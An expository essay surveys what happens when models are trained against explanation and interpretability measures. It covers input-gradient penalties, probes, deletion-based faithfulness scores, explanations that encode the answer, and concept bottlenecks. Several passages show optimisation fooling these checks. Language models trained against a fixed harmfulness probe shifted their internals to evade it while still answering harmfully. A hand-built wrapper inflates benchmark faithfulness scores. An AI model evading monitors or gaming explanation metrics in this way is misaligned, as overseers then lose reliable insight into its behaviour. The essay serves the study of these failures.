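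A held-out check has to be able to catch failures the penalty misses. Suppose a developer checks the leaking café model by setting the temperature to zero on a warm day. The prediction stays the same because the predictor treats zero as warm, so the developer wrongly concludes that temperature doesn't matter. Putting in a cold day's temperature would change the prediction and expose the leak. A check also stops being held out once a developer uses it to choose between models. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) picks the best point in training by how harmful the model's answers are on 100 test prompts, then evaluates that model on 40 prompts from a different collection.

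### Four ways to apply a measure

A measure can meet these conditions under one kind of training and fail them under another, because some kinds are much more likely to find its weaknesses.

Differentiating through the measure gives training the most information, since the slope shows how to change every parameter to improve the score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* does this with probes, small classifiers that detect a property from the values a network computes internally. It starts with language models that comply with harmful requests and penalises internal values that a probe classes as harmful. A second term in the loss keeps the models close to their original behaviour on harmless requests. When the probe stayed fixed, training moved the models' internal values to the side the probe classed as harmless, but the models still gave harmful answers.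 When the researchers updated the probe after every step, harmful answers fell substantially. A new probe trained afterwards still detected harmfulness about as well as one trained on the original models. This is encouraging, since *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* raises the worry that repeated updating will eventually leave no probe able to detect the property.

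The retrained models improved partly in an unexpected way. They rarely refused harmful requests and often misread them as harmless. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one explained that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. That answer is safe, but the developer presumably wanted the model to understand the request and decline.

A developer can also use the score as a reward. The training process then receives a score for each output but no information about how to change the parameters to fool the measure, so it has to find weaknesses by trial. Nobody knows how much harder this makes it to break a probe, but it doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a fixed "gold" model stood in for human judges. As training moved the language model away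 from its starting point, the gold model's reward rose with the square root of the distance and then declined. A developer with a good held-out check could stop near the peak.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) uses a probe indirectly, only to choose which of two answers the model should prefer. Probes held out of training stayed accurate afterwards, but they became much less accurate when an ordinary classifier was used to choose the answers. Using the probe for supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates chosen answers, had no such advantage. Toxicity is easy to see in a model's answers, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for something like deception.

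A third option is to build the explanation into the architecture, so that the model has to compute it before producing its output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that ordinary training gives a network no explanatory variables tied to its predictions, so explanations added later come without guarantees. A built-in explanation may remove the need for a penalty, but the task loss still rewards the model for passing useful information through any channel the design allows. For example, the café predictor was designed to receive only the selected features, but it still learned about the weather from a zero.

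The gentlest option is to train several models in the ordinary way and keep the one with the best score. This can help a lot if the models differ enough. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that models with equally strong target behaviour vary widely in how interpretable they are. The training objective that gives the most interpretable model also depends on the behaviour, so a developer has to measure the finished models rather than always use the same objective. Among the four ordinary models in the table, this approach picks the one with the best explanations.

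Wahi gives a limit on how far selection can go. Choosing the best of n random draws shifts the distribution of results by at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n

in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Wahi applies this to a model's outputs, but it also holds for whole models if each training run is an independent draw. The limit is 0.64 for four models and 3.6 for a hundred.

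Wahi also points out that a small shift can still be enough to find a bad model. If one ordinary training run in 10,000 produces a model that gets a top score for a bad explanation, picking the best of a hundred runs will select such a model about 1% of the time. If one run in 20 does, it will select one more than 99% of the time. The limit also covers only a single round of selection. A developer who keeps adjusting the training recipe to raise the best model's score is optimising the measure by hand, and the selection pressure grows with every round.

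## Explanations that agree with human reasons

One way to score an explanation is to compare it with the reasons a person would give for the same answer. Researchers call this agreement "plausibility" and distinguish it from "faithfulness", which is how well the explanation describes what the model computes. In the pneumonia example, doctors would find "95% severity and 5% asthma" plausible as an explanation of any of the three models, but it is faithful only to model B.

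Training for faithfulness or plausibility alone does not guarantee the other, but explanations can have both. In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) jointly train a network that highlights words in a text and a classifier that uses those words. They measure faithfulness by how the prediction changes when they delete the highlighted words or keep only those. When they rewarded faithfulness alone, the highlights scored 0.92 for faithfulness and 0.36 for plausibility, on scales from 0 to 1. When they rewarded both, the scores were 0.88 and 0.99.

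### Penalising the slope on forbidden features

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced the best-known penalty of this kind. An expert first marks what the model should ignore. The marks form a grid A with a row for each training example and a column for each input feature. A_nd is 1 if feature d should not matter for example n, and 0 otherwise. For the pneumonia records, the asthma column would be all ones and the severity column all zeros.

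The explainer is the input gradient, which is the slope of the model's output with respect to its inputs. (Gradient descent uses the slope with respect to the parameters.) A large slope on a feature means that a small change in that feature would change the output a lot. The penalty is

Σₙ Σ_d ( A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )²

where ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k for example n. For each example, the formula adds up the logarithms of the class probabilities, takes the slope of that sum with respect to each feature, drops the features the expert did not mark, and squares the rest so that positive and negative slopes both count.

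With two classes, death and survival, the slope with respect to asthma works out as

(1 − 2p) × (slope of the risk score with respect to asthma)

where p is the predicted risk of death. Model A's score has a slope of −2. For an asthmatic with the most severe pneumonia, p is 0.12 and the squared slope is 2.32. For model B the same patient adds only 0.003. The formula also has an odd gap, because it gives zero for any patient whose predicted risk is exactly 50%, however much the model relies on asthma. Most patients are not at 50%, so the total still separates A from B.

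Ross and colleagues also considered rewarding large slopes on relevant features. They decided against it because even a relevant feature should have a small slope when the model is far from changing its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large the slope should be. They used log probabilities because these worked best in practice. Another reason to use slopes is that they are fast to compute. On images of handwritten digits, an input gradient took 0.000045 seconds. LIME, a popular explainer that changes the input many times and fits a simple model to the results, took 1.54 seconds.

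They tested the penalty on data with planted shortcuts. In one test, they put a grey square in a corner of each digit image. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. When they penalised the slopes on the square's pixels, test accuracy rose to 96%, matching the same network's accuracy on the original images.

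In another test, they added four flower measurements to tumour records so that the type of flower matched the type of tumour. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test records. A network trained with a penalty for relying on those measurements was almost equally accurate with or without them.

A third dataset had small coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. With ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule. Penalising it for using the corners made it learn the top-row rule instead, and marking 50 images, or 0.2% of the data, was enough if every training step included some of them.

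These results are good evidence that the penalty changed what the networks relied on. Randomising the grey square or removing the flowers tests that reliance directly, without using input gradients.

### A zero penalty with full reliance on asthma

Ross and colleagues describe input gradients as "necessarily faithful to the model". That is true for very small changes around a given input, but a patient either has asthma or doesn't, and going from one to the other is a large change. Suppose model D gives each patient the score

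−3 + 3x₁ − 2(3x₂² − 2x₂³)

The part in brackets is 0 when x₂ = 0 and 3 − 2 = 1 when x₂ = 1. Every patient's x₂ is either 0 or 1, so D gives every patient the same score as model A. Asthma still takes the risk for the most severe cases from 50% down to 12%. But the slope of the bracketed part is

6x₂ − 6x₂² = 6x₂(1 − x₂)

which is 0 at both x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The penalty is therefore exactly zero for every patient. D has A's task loss and a perfect explanation score, so it beats A at every λ above zero.

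D's score has a steep slope at x₂ = 0.5, but the penalty never includes that slope because x₂ is 1 for patients with a history of asthma and 0 for everyone else. The same effect is possible without the cubic formula. The networks in these experiments use units that output zero up to a threshold and rise in a straight line after it. Two such units can produce a function that is flat near 0, climbs between 0.25 and 0.75, and is flat again near 1.

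This trick needs gaps between the values in the data. If a function has zero slope everywhere along a range, it is constant on that range. But the gaps can be very small. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that adding a small, fast ripple to a model's loss can change its slope a lot while hardly changing its value. The same idea works on model A's score. Add

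(1/100π) × sin(200πx₂)

and the score changes by at most 0.0032 anywhere, but the ripple's slope is +2 at x₂ = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, which cancels A's slope of −2. Even a continuous feature could then escape the penalty if the records round it to two decimal places. A network probably wouldn't learn such a fast ripple by accident. A flat step between 0 and 1 is much easier to learn, and a yes-or-no feature needs nothing more.

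Training doesn't necessarily produce these solutions. The grey squares had only ten shades in the training images, so a network's output could have been flat at each shade and jumped in between. The recovery in test accuracy suggests that this didn't happen.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) tries to close the gap by penalising the largest slope within a distance ε of each example when only the forbidden features vary. If ε is slightly more than 0.5, the search covers everything from x₂ = 0 to x₂ = 1 and would find D's steepest slope of −3. If no slope in that range is steeper than g, asthma can't change the score by more than g. With ε = 0.1, though, a network could stay flat for a tenth of the way from each end and climb in the middle. Finding the largest slope exactly is also intractable for complex networks, so the method relies on approximations.

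*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) avoids the problem by comparing pairs of inputs that differ only in the forbidden attribute. For each input, it calculates how much every learned feature contributes to each class, then uses the differences within a pair to correct the model. A single pair of patients who differ only in asthma would expose D, since their scores differ by 2. Such pairs are easy to make from hospital records, where a developer can edit one field, but harder to get for photographs, because the two images must match in everything else.

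### Adding the same function to every logit

Some explainers have a different weakness, which comes from how classifiers produce probabilities. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits f₁, f₂, … with the softmax formula

pᵢ = e^(fᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the task loss. The top and bottom of the softmax fraction are both multiplied by e^(g(x)), which cancels. But the slope of each logit changes by the slope of g, and g can be any function.

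We can write model A with a death logit of −3 + 3x₁ − 2x₂ and a survival logit of 0. Adding 2x₂ to both changes the death logit to −3 + 3x₁ and the survival logit to 2x₂. A severe case with asthma now has logits of 0 and 2, which still gives a 12% risk of death. An explainer that measures asthma's effect by the slope of the death logit would report a strong effect before the change and none after it. The change would also reduce a penalty on that slope to zero without altering any prediction.

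The penalty of Ross and colleagues doesn't have this problem because it uses log-probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log pᵢ = fᵢ − log Σⱼ e^(fⱼ)

Adding g to every logit raises both terms on the right by g, so their difference and its slope don't change. This doesn't help against model D, whose probabilities are themselves flat in x₂ at both 0 and 1.

In practice, logit slopes are less arbitrary than the algebra allows. Srinivas and Fleuret trained an image classifier with a penalty on the overall size of these slopes, which lowered its accuracy from 78.01% to 76.60%. Its slopes became better at identifying pixels that could be replaced without hurting accuracy. They also identified such pixels for an ordinary network better than that network's own slopes did. Srinivas and Fleuret still advise against using logit slopes to explain classifiers, because they think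 the slopes reflect what the network has learned about how images look more than how it distinguishes classes.

### Training on the words people highlight

For text, annotators usually give their reasons by highlighting the words that justify a label, and the penalty measures how far the explainer's importance scores are from those highlights. This requires more from annotators than a list of forbidden features does, because the penalty treats every unmarked word as irrelevant and also sets how important the marked words should be.

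Ferreira and colleagues tested whether such training changes what a classifier relies on. They trained a language model to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using 6,920 sentences and 15 random seeds for each method. The penalty applied to the top layer's attention weights, which set how much the model's final summary draws on each position in the text. As a check, they used other attribution methods that were not used in training.

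They also tried attention rollout, which combines attention weights from all layers, and a stricter form of training that forces the explanation penalty close to the lowest value they could reach. The figures below are AUC scores in percent, so 50 means an explainer ranks highlighted words no better than chance. The last column is F1, a measure of classification quality out of 100, on Yelp reviews, which were not in the training data.

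| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | F1 on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 94.4 |
| Penalty on attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 95.1 |
| Penalty on rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 94.8 |
| Strict, attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 94.5 |
| Strict, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 92.4 |

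The penalty on attention raised attention's own score by 43 points. The score for ALTI, which tracks how words influence one another from layer to layer, rose by 5.5 points, and the other methods' scores hardly changed. The network can improve attention's score without much change in the others by doing the unwanted computation in lower layers, or by rescaling the values that attention combines to compensate for the new weights. With the ordinary penalty on rollout, the explanation term had little effect on training. Only the strict version with rollout raised the classifier's plausibility scores under every method.

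The ordinary attention penalty improved average results on new kinds of review, by 0.7 points on Yelp and on IMDB film reviews and by 0.2 on Amazon reviews of films and television. These gains are smaller than the normal variation between seeds, and they arose partly because fewer runs did very badly. They don't seem to come from the classifiers having more plausible reasons. The strict rollout classifiers had the most plausible reasons but did worse than ordinary ones on all four new sets of reviews. Among individual runs, plausibility didn't predict performance on new reviews either.

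The strict classifiers may have done poorly because the highlights leave out words that are useful for prediction, or because forcing attention into a given pattern is a bad way to make a network use the right words. Ferreira and colleagues suggest both explanations but don't test which is correct. They also studied only one pretrained model and one task.

In later work, the benefits vary widely. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, applied a similar attention penalty to four small language models on 14 versions of classification tasks. Average performance improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task version. Most of BERT's improvements were consistent across runs, but none of GPT-Neo's were. The most encouraging result was in detecting whether a sentence contains an argument, where BERT's F1 rose by 14% on topics that were not in the training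 data and by 1% on familiar ones. Each combination was run only three times, so even the consistent results are tentative.

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) similarly find that adding rationales to a language model's training data sometimes lowers its performance and sometimes makes it more reliable, depending on how difficult the task is.

### When the human reasons are wrong or incomplete

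One objection to all these methods is that people may not know the right reasons, and annotators often disagree. When Kamp and colleagues trained models on highlights from several annotators of hateful posts, using every word that anyone had marked mostly worked better than using only the words that everyone had marked, so the disputed words seem to have carried useful information. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) notes that ambiguity in human rationales limits how closely any model can match them, so a low agreement score may reflect the annotation rather than a bad explanation. It adds that its results depend on the attribution method, and that closer agreement with people doesn't guarantee an explanation of what causes the model's output.

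The usual reply is that developers only need to rule out shortcuts they already know about, not supply a complete set of correct reasons. Someone can know that a grey square is irrelevant to identifying a digit without being able to say which pixels make it a 7. Ross and colleagues also use a soft penalty because experts' marks may be imprecise, so a model can still use a marked feature if it helps enough. I think the evidence supports this reply for shortcuts that are easy to isolate, as in the planted-shortcut experiments.

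The reply is weaker when the same information appears in several places. If a hospital's records also list inhaler prescriptions, a network that can't use the asthma field could learn nearly the same rule from the prescriptions, and the expert would have to mark those too.

The reply also does not cover shortcuts that nobody has noticed. Ross and colleagues propose finding these by training a series of models. After training the first, the developer finds the features with the largest slopes, penalises them, and trains a second model that has to work differently. Repeating this gives an expert several accurate models to choose from. On the digits with grey squares, one extra round restored normal test accuracy, although nobody had marked the squares. In some later rounds the networks began to use the squares again, so the expert still has to inspect each model.

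A developer can also mark what is relevant and use the marks only to check finished models. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan trained two digit classifiers on images with a coloured square in the corner. The colour matched the digit in one classifier's training images and was random in the other's. Both scored above 98% on test images where the colour matched. But the most important pixel was part of the digit in 69.9% of images for the classifier trained with random colours, and in 4.8% for the other, which had learned to rely on the square. Someone who knew only where the digit was could run this check without suspecting the square. Marking what is relevant is easy for a digit but much harder for a pneumonia record, where doctors can't mark all the relevant fields with confidence.

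## Explanations that are faithful to the model

A classifier can learn to produce explanations that match the reasons doctors want while relying on asthma as heavily as before. A developer can instead leave the doctors' reasons out of the loss and reward explanations for describing the model correctly. That wouldn't rule out model A, but a reader would get an accurate explanation of the model and could reject the model on that basis.

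Researchers test predictions that follow from an explanation because they can't compare it directly with the network's computation. Local fidelity measures how well the explanation predicts the model's outputs for slightly different inputs. Sufficiency measures whether the model gives the same answer when it sees only the parts of the input that the explanation highlights. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence drops when those parts are removed.

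### Training a network to be nearly linear

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, train networks for local fidelity with a method called ExpO. The explanation of a prediction is a linear function g that imitates the model f near the input x. It gives each feature one weight, which estimates how much the output would change if that feature rose by one unit. Its error is

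average over points x′ near x of (g(x′) − f(x′))²

ExpO defines "near" with random noise. It rescales every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and adds normally distributed noise to each, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in training and 0.1 in testing.

During training, the method draws several such points around an example, runs the model on them, and fits the best linear function to the outputs. The penalty is the average squared error of that fit. Suppose a model has one feature and the points are −1, 0 and 1. If the outputs are 0, 1 and 2, a line fits them exactly and the penalty is zero. If the outputs are 1, 0 and 1, the best line is flat at ⅔, the squared errors are 1/9, 4/9 and 1/9, and the penalty is 0.22. Gradient descent can lower the penalty only by making the model closer to linear at those points. The method doesn't need an expert to mark features, but the computation for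 the fit grows with the cube of the number of features. Plumb and colleagues therefore also offer a faster version that varies one random feature at a time.

On a house-price dataset, ExpO cut the error of LIME's explanations from 0.140 to 0.057, while the network's prediction error hardly changed (0.14 and 0.15). On a wine-quality dataset, explanation error fell from 0.033 to 0.0025. Plumb and colleagues report that the smallest improvements were around 25%, though a few in their results are nearer 20%. On records of deaths in hospital, explanation error fell by half or more with no effect on accuracy.

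They also ran a user study in which participants saw a predicted house price with an explanation and had to raise the price by a fixed amount, changing one feature at a time and getting a new explanation after each change. The 54 people whose results counted needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO network and 11.45 with an ordinary one. When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose ExpO's, 11 chose the ordinary network's, and 15 had no preference. Some of those who preferred the ordinary network said it got them to the target faster, probably because its outputs sometimes jumped there unexpectedly.

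This is good evidence that the measure remained meaningful after training optimized it, since the number of steps wasn't part of the loss. But the task is close to what the penalty measures, because both depend on predicting the effects of small changes. The study also hid the feature names, so it didn't test whether people would spot a bad reason.

ExpO wouldn't remove a bad reason either. Model A's risk score is already linear, so its penalty is zero. Model D gives every real patient the same score as A, but its score follows a curve between "no asthma" and "asthma", so ExpO penalizes it. The penalty therefore depends on how the model treats patients who can't exist, such as one with an asthma value of 0.6. A model could behave one way on these and another way on real patients. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier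 work in which Slack and colleagues built classifiers that do this, to keep LIME from revealing the classifiers' reliance on a sensitive feature.

ExpO's networks don't seem to have learned the trick. Plumb and colleagues also tested them with MAPLE, an explainer that takes its neighbourhoods from the data. MAPLE's errors at real test points fell too, from 0.057 to 0.028 on house prices.

### Deleting the highlighted words

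Adding a little noise to a film review makes less sense than adding it to a house's age, so researchers who study text usually delete words. Let c be the model's confidence in its predicted label when it reads the whole review. Hsia and colleagues define

sufficiency = confidence from the highlighted words alone − c

comprehensiveness = c − confidence from the remaining words

Higher is better for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, although ERASER, the benchmark that popularised these measures, gives sufficiency the opposite sign. If a model is 70% confident that a review is positive, and 40% confident once the highlighted words are deleted, comprehensiveness is 0.3. Adding the two scores cancels c, the model's confidence on the full input, so their sum can't exceed 1.

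The model learned from whole reviews, so when words are removed, its confidence might drop because those words mattered or because it has never seen such a text. Hsia and colleagues show how badly this can distort the scores. They train a detector to distinguish whole reviews, highlighted words and leftover words, and wrap it around an existing model. The wrapper passes whole reviews to the original model, but outputs 100% confidence in the predicted label for highlighted words and 0% for leftovers.

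They applied this to several explainers on a dataset of film reviews. The classifier's F1 was 92.4 with and without the wrapper.

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, highlighting random words scores higher than any real explainer does without it. The detector was right for 85% to 94% of inputs here, and a perfect detector would raise the scores further.

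Hsia and colleagues built the wrapper by hand, but gradient descent could learn the same behavior from a loss that rewards comprehensiveness. The task loss covers only whole reviews and the penalty covers mostly pieces of them, so a network that can tell the two apart can satisfy each separately. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini rewarded faithfulness and reached a score of 0.92, but they measured it by deleting words, which can't rule out this behavior.

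Hsia and colleagues defend a wrapper like this against the charge of cheating. They argue that a benchmark exists so that people will try hard to raise the score, and that raising the score on a good benchmark requires real progress. They don't conclude that the project is hopeless. Researchers proposed and criticised many definitions of privacy before arriving at differential privacy, which is rigorous and now widely used, and work on explanation may follow the same course.

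Retraining a model on reviews with the important words removed makes such inputs familiar, but the score then describes the retrained model instead of the one that needed explaining. Retraining also doesn't address explanations that reveal the answer.

### Explanations that carry the answer

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question, and two of its input features are coin flips that have nothing to do with the answer. An explainer reads the whole input, works out the answer, and highlights feature 1 if it is "no" and feature 2 if it is "yes". A second network, trained alongside the explainer, has to predict the answer from the highlighted feature. It can always do so correctly by looking at which feature was highlighted and ignoring the result of the coin flip. The explanation is as short as possible and sufficient for the second network, but it misleads the reader into thinking that the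 model based its answer on a coin flip.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that training can favour explanations of this kind. The result covers methods that train a selector and a predictor together and penalise the number of features selected. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution under that loss selects at most one feature. L2X classified 96.0% of images of handwritten digits correctly using a single pixel from each. A single pixel's value cannot identify a digit, so the selector must have classified the image itself and encoded the digit in its choice of pixel.

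The leak in the café example, where a zero for temperature came to mean "warm", is a related failure. Ellinson and colleagues trace it to a difference between the intended loss and the one that methods such as L2X minimise. The intended loss scores a predictor that receives only the values of the selected features. The loss in use scores a predictor that also receives a blank for every missing feature and can use the blank as information. In cases like the café, the intended solution therefore does not minimise the loss in use, which is why they call that loss ill-posed.

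Their proof covers more cases than the one by Jethani and colleagues, including numerical outcomes and any number of labels. For a feature whose two ranges are equally likely, their proof describes a solution that misses the feature half the time. In their experiments, INVASE identified such a feature in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%.

Filling in each missing feature with a random value that fits with the selected ones doesn't rule out leakage. Ellinson and colleagues argue that it does, because the predictor's inputs then look just like real data. But their argument treats the choice of features as fixed in advance, and a selector chooses after reading the input. Suppose one feature is a coin flip unrelated to the answer. When the answer is "yes", the selector keeps the flip if it is heads and otherwise lets a fresh flip replace it. When the answer is "no", it keeps the flip only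 if it is tails. The predictor then sees heads 75% of the time for "yes" and 25% of the time for "no", so it can guess the answer correctly 75% of the time, even though its inputs still look like ordinary coin flips. Their tests found no leakage, possibly because selecting one truly informative feature would usually be more efficient.

Jethani and colleagues instead stop the predictor from adapting to the selector. Their method, REAL-X, trains the predictor on inputs with randomly chosen features missing. The predictor learns that coin flips don't help it predict, whether or not they are selected, so the selector gains nothing by using them as signals. A separate model trained the same way, EVAL-X, checks other methods. It classified only 11.4% of digits correctly from L2X's single pixels, about the same as guessing, and 86.7% from REAL-X's selections. When two radiologists ranked four methods'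 explanations of 50 chest X-rays, REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

One drawback is that the predictor has to handle any subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. REAL-X was also less accurate on the digits than a model that used every pixel (93.8% against 97.8%).

EVAL-X can pass an explanation that doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. Hsia and colleagues take a film classifier's predicted label and highlight the words in the review that are most typical of that label. With ten words, EVAL-X recovers the correct label 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier itself. That drop is small enough to pass the test as they apply it, because the highlighted words are real evidence for the label, and EVAL-X measures only that. But any classifier that gave the same label would get the same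 explanation, however it reached that label.

A definition from Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that Reveal All through the Definition of Encoding*, helps to show what has gone wrong. An explanation encodes the answer if

P(label | values shown, and the explainer chose them) ≠ P(label | values shown)

In the coin example, the left side is 100% for the correct answer and the right side is 50%. For the film reviews, suppose that 80% of reviews containing the word "great" are positive. If the explainer highlights "great" only after the classifier has predicted "positive", and the classifier is nearly always right, the left side is close to 100%. The extra 20 points come from parts of the review that the explanation leaves out. To pass this test, an explanation has to show whatever informative features went into choosing it. The definition is harder to use as a loss term,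 because a developer would need two more models to estimate the two probabilities, and training could exploit the errors of either.

### What attributions can't reveal

The failures so far come from particular measures, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on a whole class of explainers, including the popular SHAP and integrated gradients. The limit applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output on that input and its output on some baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score comes from its own function. The proof also assumes that the model can be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions,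 the attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves near an input.

For example, suppose severity is the only feature, and a patient has a severity of 0.5 against a baseline of 0. One model's risk score is −3 + 3x₁, where x₁ is severity, so it rises from −3 at the baseline to −1.5 for this patient. Another model's score rises from −3 to −1 as severity goes from 0 to 0.4, then falls at the same rate, so it also reaches −1.5 at 0.5. Completeness requires an attribution of 1.5 in both cases. But if the patient gets slightly worse, the risk goes up in the first model and down in the second. Anyone who has only the attribution must make the same prediction for both models, and will be wrong about one.

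Experiments on images point to a related problem. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that, with standard colours, attributions shifted towards watermarks no matter how the researchers had trained the model.

The theorem doesn't cover explainers that aren't complete attributions, such as the slope of the score at 0.5, which would distinguish the two models. Running each model on a severity of 0.55 would also settle the question, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test once someone has decided what they want to know.

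The theorem also allows any model in the class, whereas explanation-based training narrows the choice. ExpO would penalise the second model heavily for its sharp bend at 0.4, so a developer who used ExpO could be more confident that a positive attribution means rising risk. This supports training on explanation quality, because the model has to provide the guarantee when the explainer can't.

### Building the explanation into the model

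Deleting words can produce inputs that are unfamiliar to the model. Madsen and colleagues (2024) address this by fine-tuning language models on texts with some words masked, so that deletion tests measure something meaningful. This training should also penalize Hsia's wrapper trick, because the task loss now covers incomplete texts, and a network that gave zero confidence to the right answer on all of them would make more errors. The protection is only partial, because a network could still treat the particular gaps left by an explainer differently from random ones.

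*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a 2026 report by Guide Labs, extends this to pretraining. The developer's language model, Steerling-8B, is trained to fill in masked words, so it always has a learned representation for a missing word. The report requires a faithful explanation to predict the effect of an intervention, and the intervention must be of a kind that occurred in the model's training.

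Steerling-8B also has a concept bottleneck. In the original design, by Koh and colleagues (2020), a network first estimates a set of concepts that people have named and labelled, then computes its answer from those estimates alone. In a linear version, anyone can see how much each concept contributed, and changing a concept changes the output by exactly the predicted amount.

This can still mislead, because a concept's value can contain more information than its name suggests. Suppose a bottleneck has one concept, "severe pneumonia", which the network estimates as a number c between 0 and 1, and the final layer computes the risk score as 6.25 × (c − 0.95).

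| Patient | c | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, no asthma | 0.95 | 0 |
| Severe, asthma | 0.63 | −2 |
| Mild, no asthma | 0.47 | −3 |
| Mild, asthma | 0.15 | −5 |

Every severe case is above 0.5 and every mild case is below it, so the concept classifies all four patients correctly. The scores match model A's. The explanation attributes every prediction to severity alone, and raising or lowering c has the effect expected from the explanation. But asthma still lowers the score by two points. Researchers call this concept leakage. A loss that pushes c towards 0 or 1 makes leakage harder, but in a model with many concepts, small differences in their values are enough to cause it because the final layer can amplify them.

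Steerling-8B has over 33,000 named concepts, a larger set of unnamed ones, and a residual for anything left over. If h is the network's internal state just before it chooses a word, then

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

and each part makes its own contribution to the score of every possible next word. Guide Labs stresses that this breakdown is exact. But the residual is defined as h minus the other two parts, so the sum would be exact even if the concepts were random. The breakdown is informative only if the residual is small and the concepts mean what their names suggest, and no algebra guarantees either. The report acknowledges that a large residual would make the explanation vacuous.

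Guide Labs therefore relies on further loss terms and training tricks. One term compares the named concepts with labels for passages of text. Another penalizes unnamed concepts that repeat what the named ones contain. Guide Labs also drops the residual at random during training to keep the network from depending on it too much. To counter leakage, Koh and colleagues trained the final layer separately from the concept estimates and gave it the correct labels instead of the estimates, so that its errors couldn't push extra information into the concepts.

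Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. It also finds that larger versions rely more on the concepts and less on the residual to make predictions. If these results hold up, building an explanation into a model reduces performance much less than many researchers have assumed. However, these are the developer's own measurements, and several track properties that the training losses reward directly.

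A more independent check would be to test for leakage. Among patients with equally severe pneumonia, c should not indicate who has asthma, but in the table it always does. A developer could discover this by training a probe to predict asthma from c, but only if they thought to test for asthma.

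## Explanations that are simple and usable by a reader

Steerling-8B has too many named concepts for anyone to read all their contributions, even if every one were accurate. A developer who wants explanations that people can use might reward short ones, or ones that let a reader predict the model's behavior. An explanation can meet one of these goals without meeting the other, though researchers often treat them as the same. The rule "Flag every patient whose twelve-digit record number is prime" is very short but takes hours to apply by hand. A chart with a line for every combination of symptoms might fill a hundred pages, but a nurse could find the right line in seconds.

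### Counting bits and counting correct predictions

Description length measures shortness. It is the number of bits needed to state an explanation and then correct its mistakes:

description length = bits for the explanation + bits for what it gets wrong

The second term stops a developer from shortening an explanation by leaving out whatever is awkward. Suppose a network labels 1,000 patients as high or low risk. Listing the labels one by one takes 1,000 bits. If an explanation gives the wrong label for a fraction p of n patients, identifying those patients takes about

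n × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

bits. The figures below compare two invented explanations.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Correct labels | Bits for exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of labels | 1,000 | 100% | 0 | 1,000 |
| Small tree | 50 | 90% | 469 | 519 |
| Large tree | 300 | 99% | 81 | 381 |

The large tree has the shorter total description, although it takes six times as many bits to state. With fewer than about 640 patients, the small tree's total would be shorter, because there would be too few exceptions to justify the large tree's extra detail.

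Simulatability measures how well a reader who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats it as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor has to be a person or a language model. Readers can often guess the output without any explanation, so researchers usually report a difference:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

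A doctor in a hurry might predict better with the small tree, even though it is wrong for 10% of patients. With enough time, the same doctor would predict better with the large one. Simulatability therefore depends on the reader and the time available, unlike description length.

A model can score well on either measure and still be bad. A network that gives every patient the same risk has a very short description and is perfectly predictable, so only the task loss rules it out. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses every request containing the word "bomb" and no others. That is a poor policy, but a reader who knows the rule can tell when the model will refuse too much or too little.

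### Fitting a tree to the network

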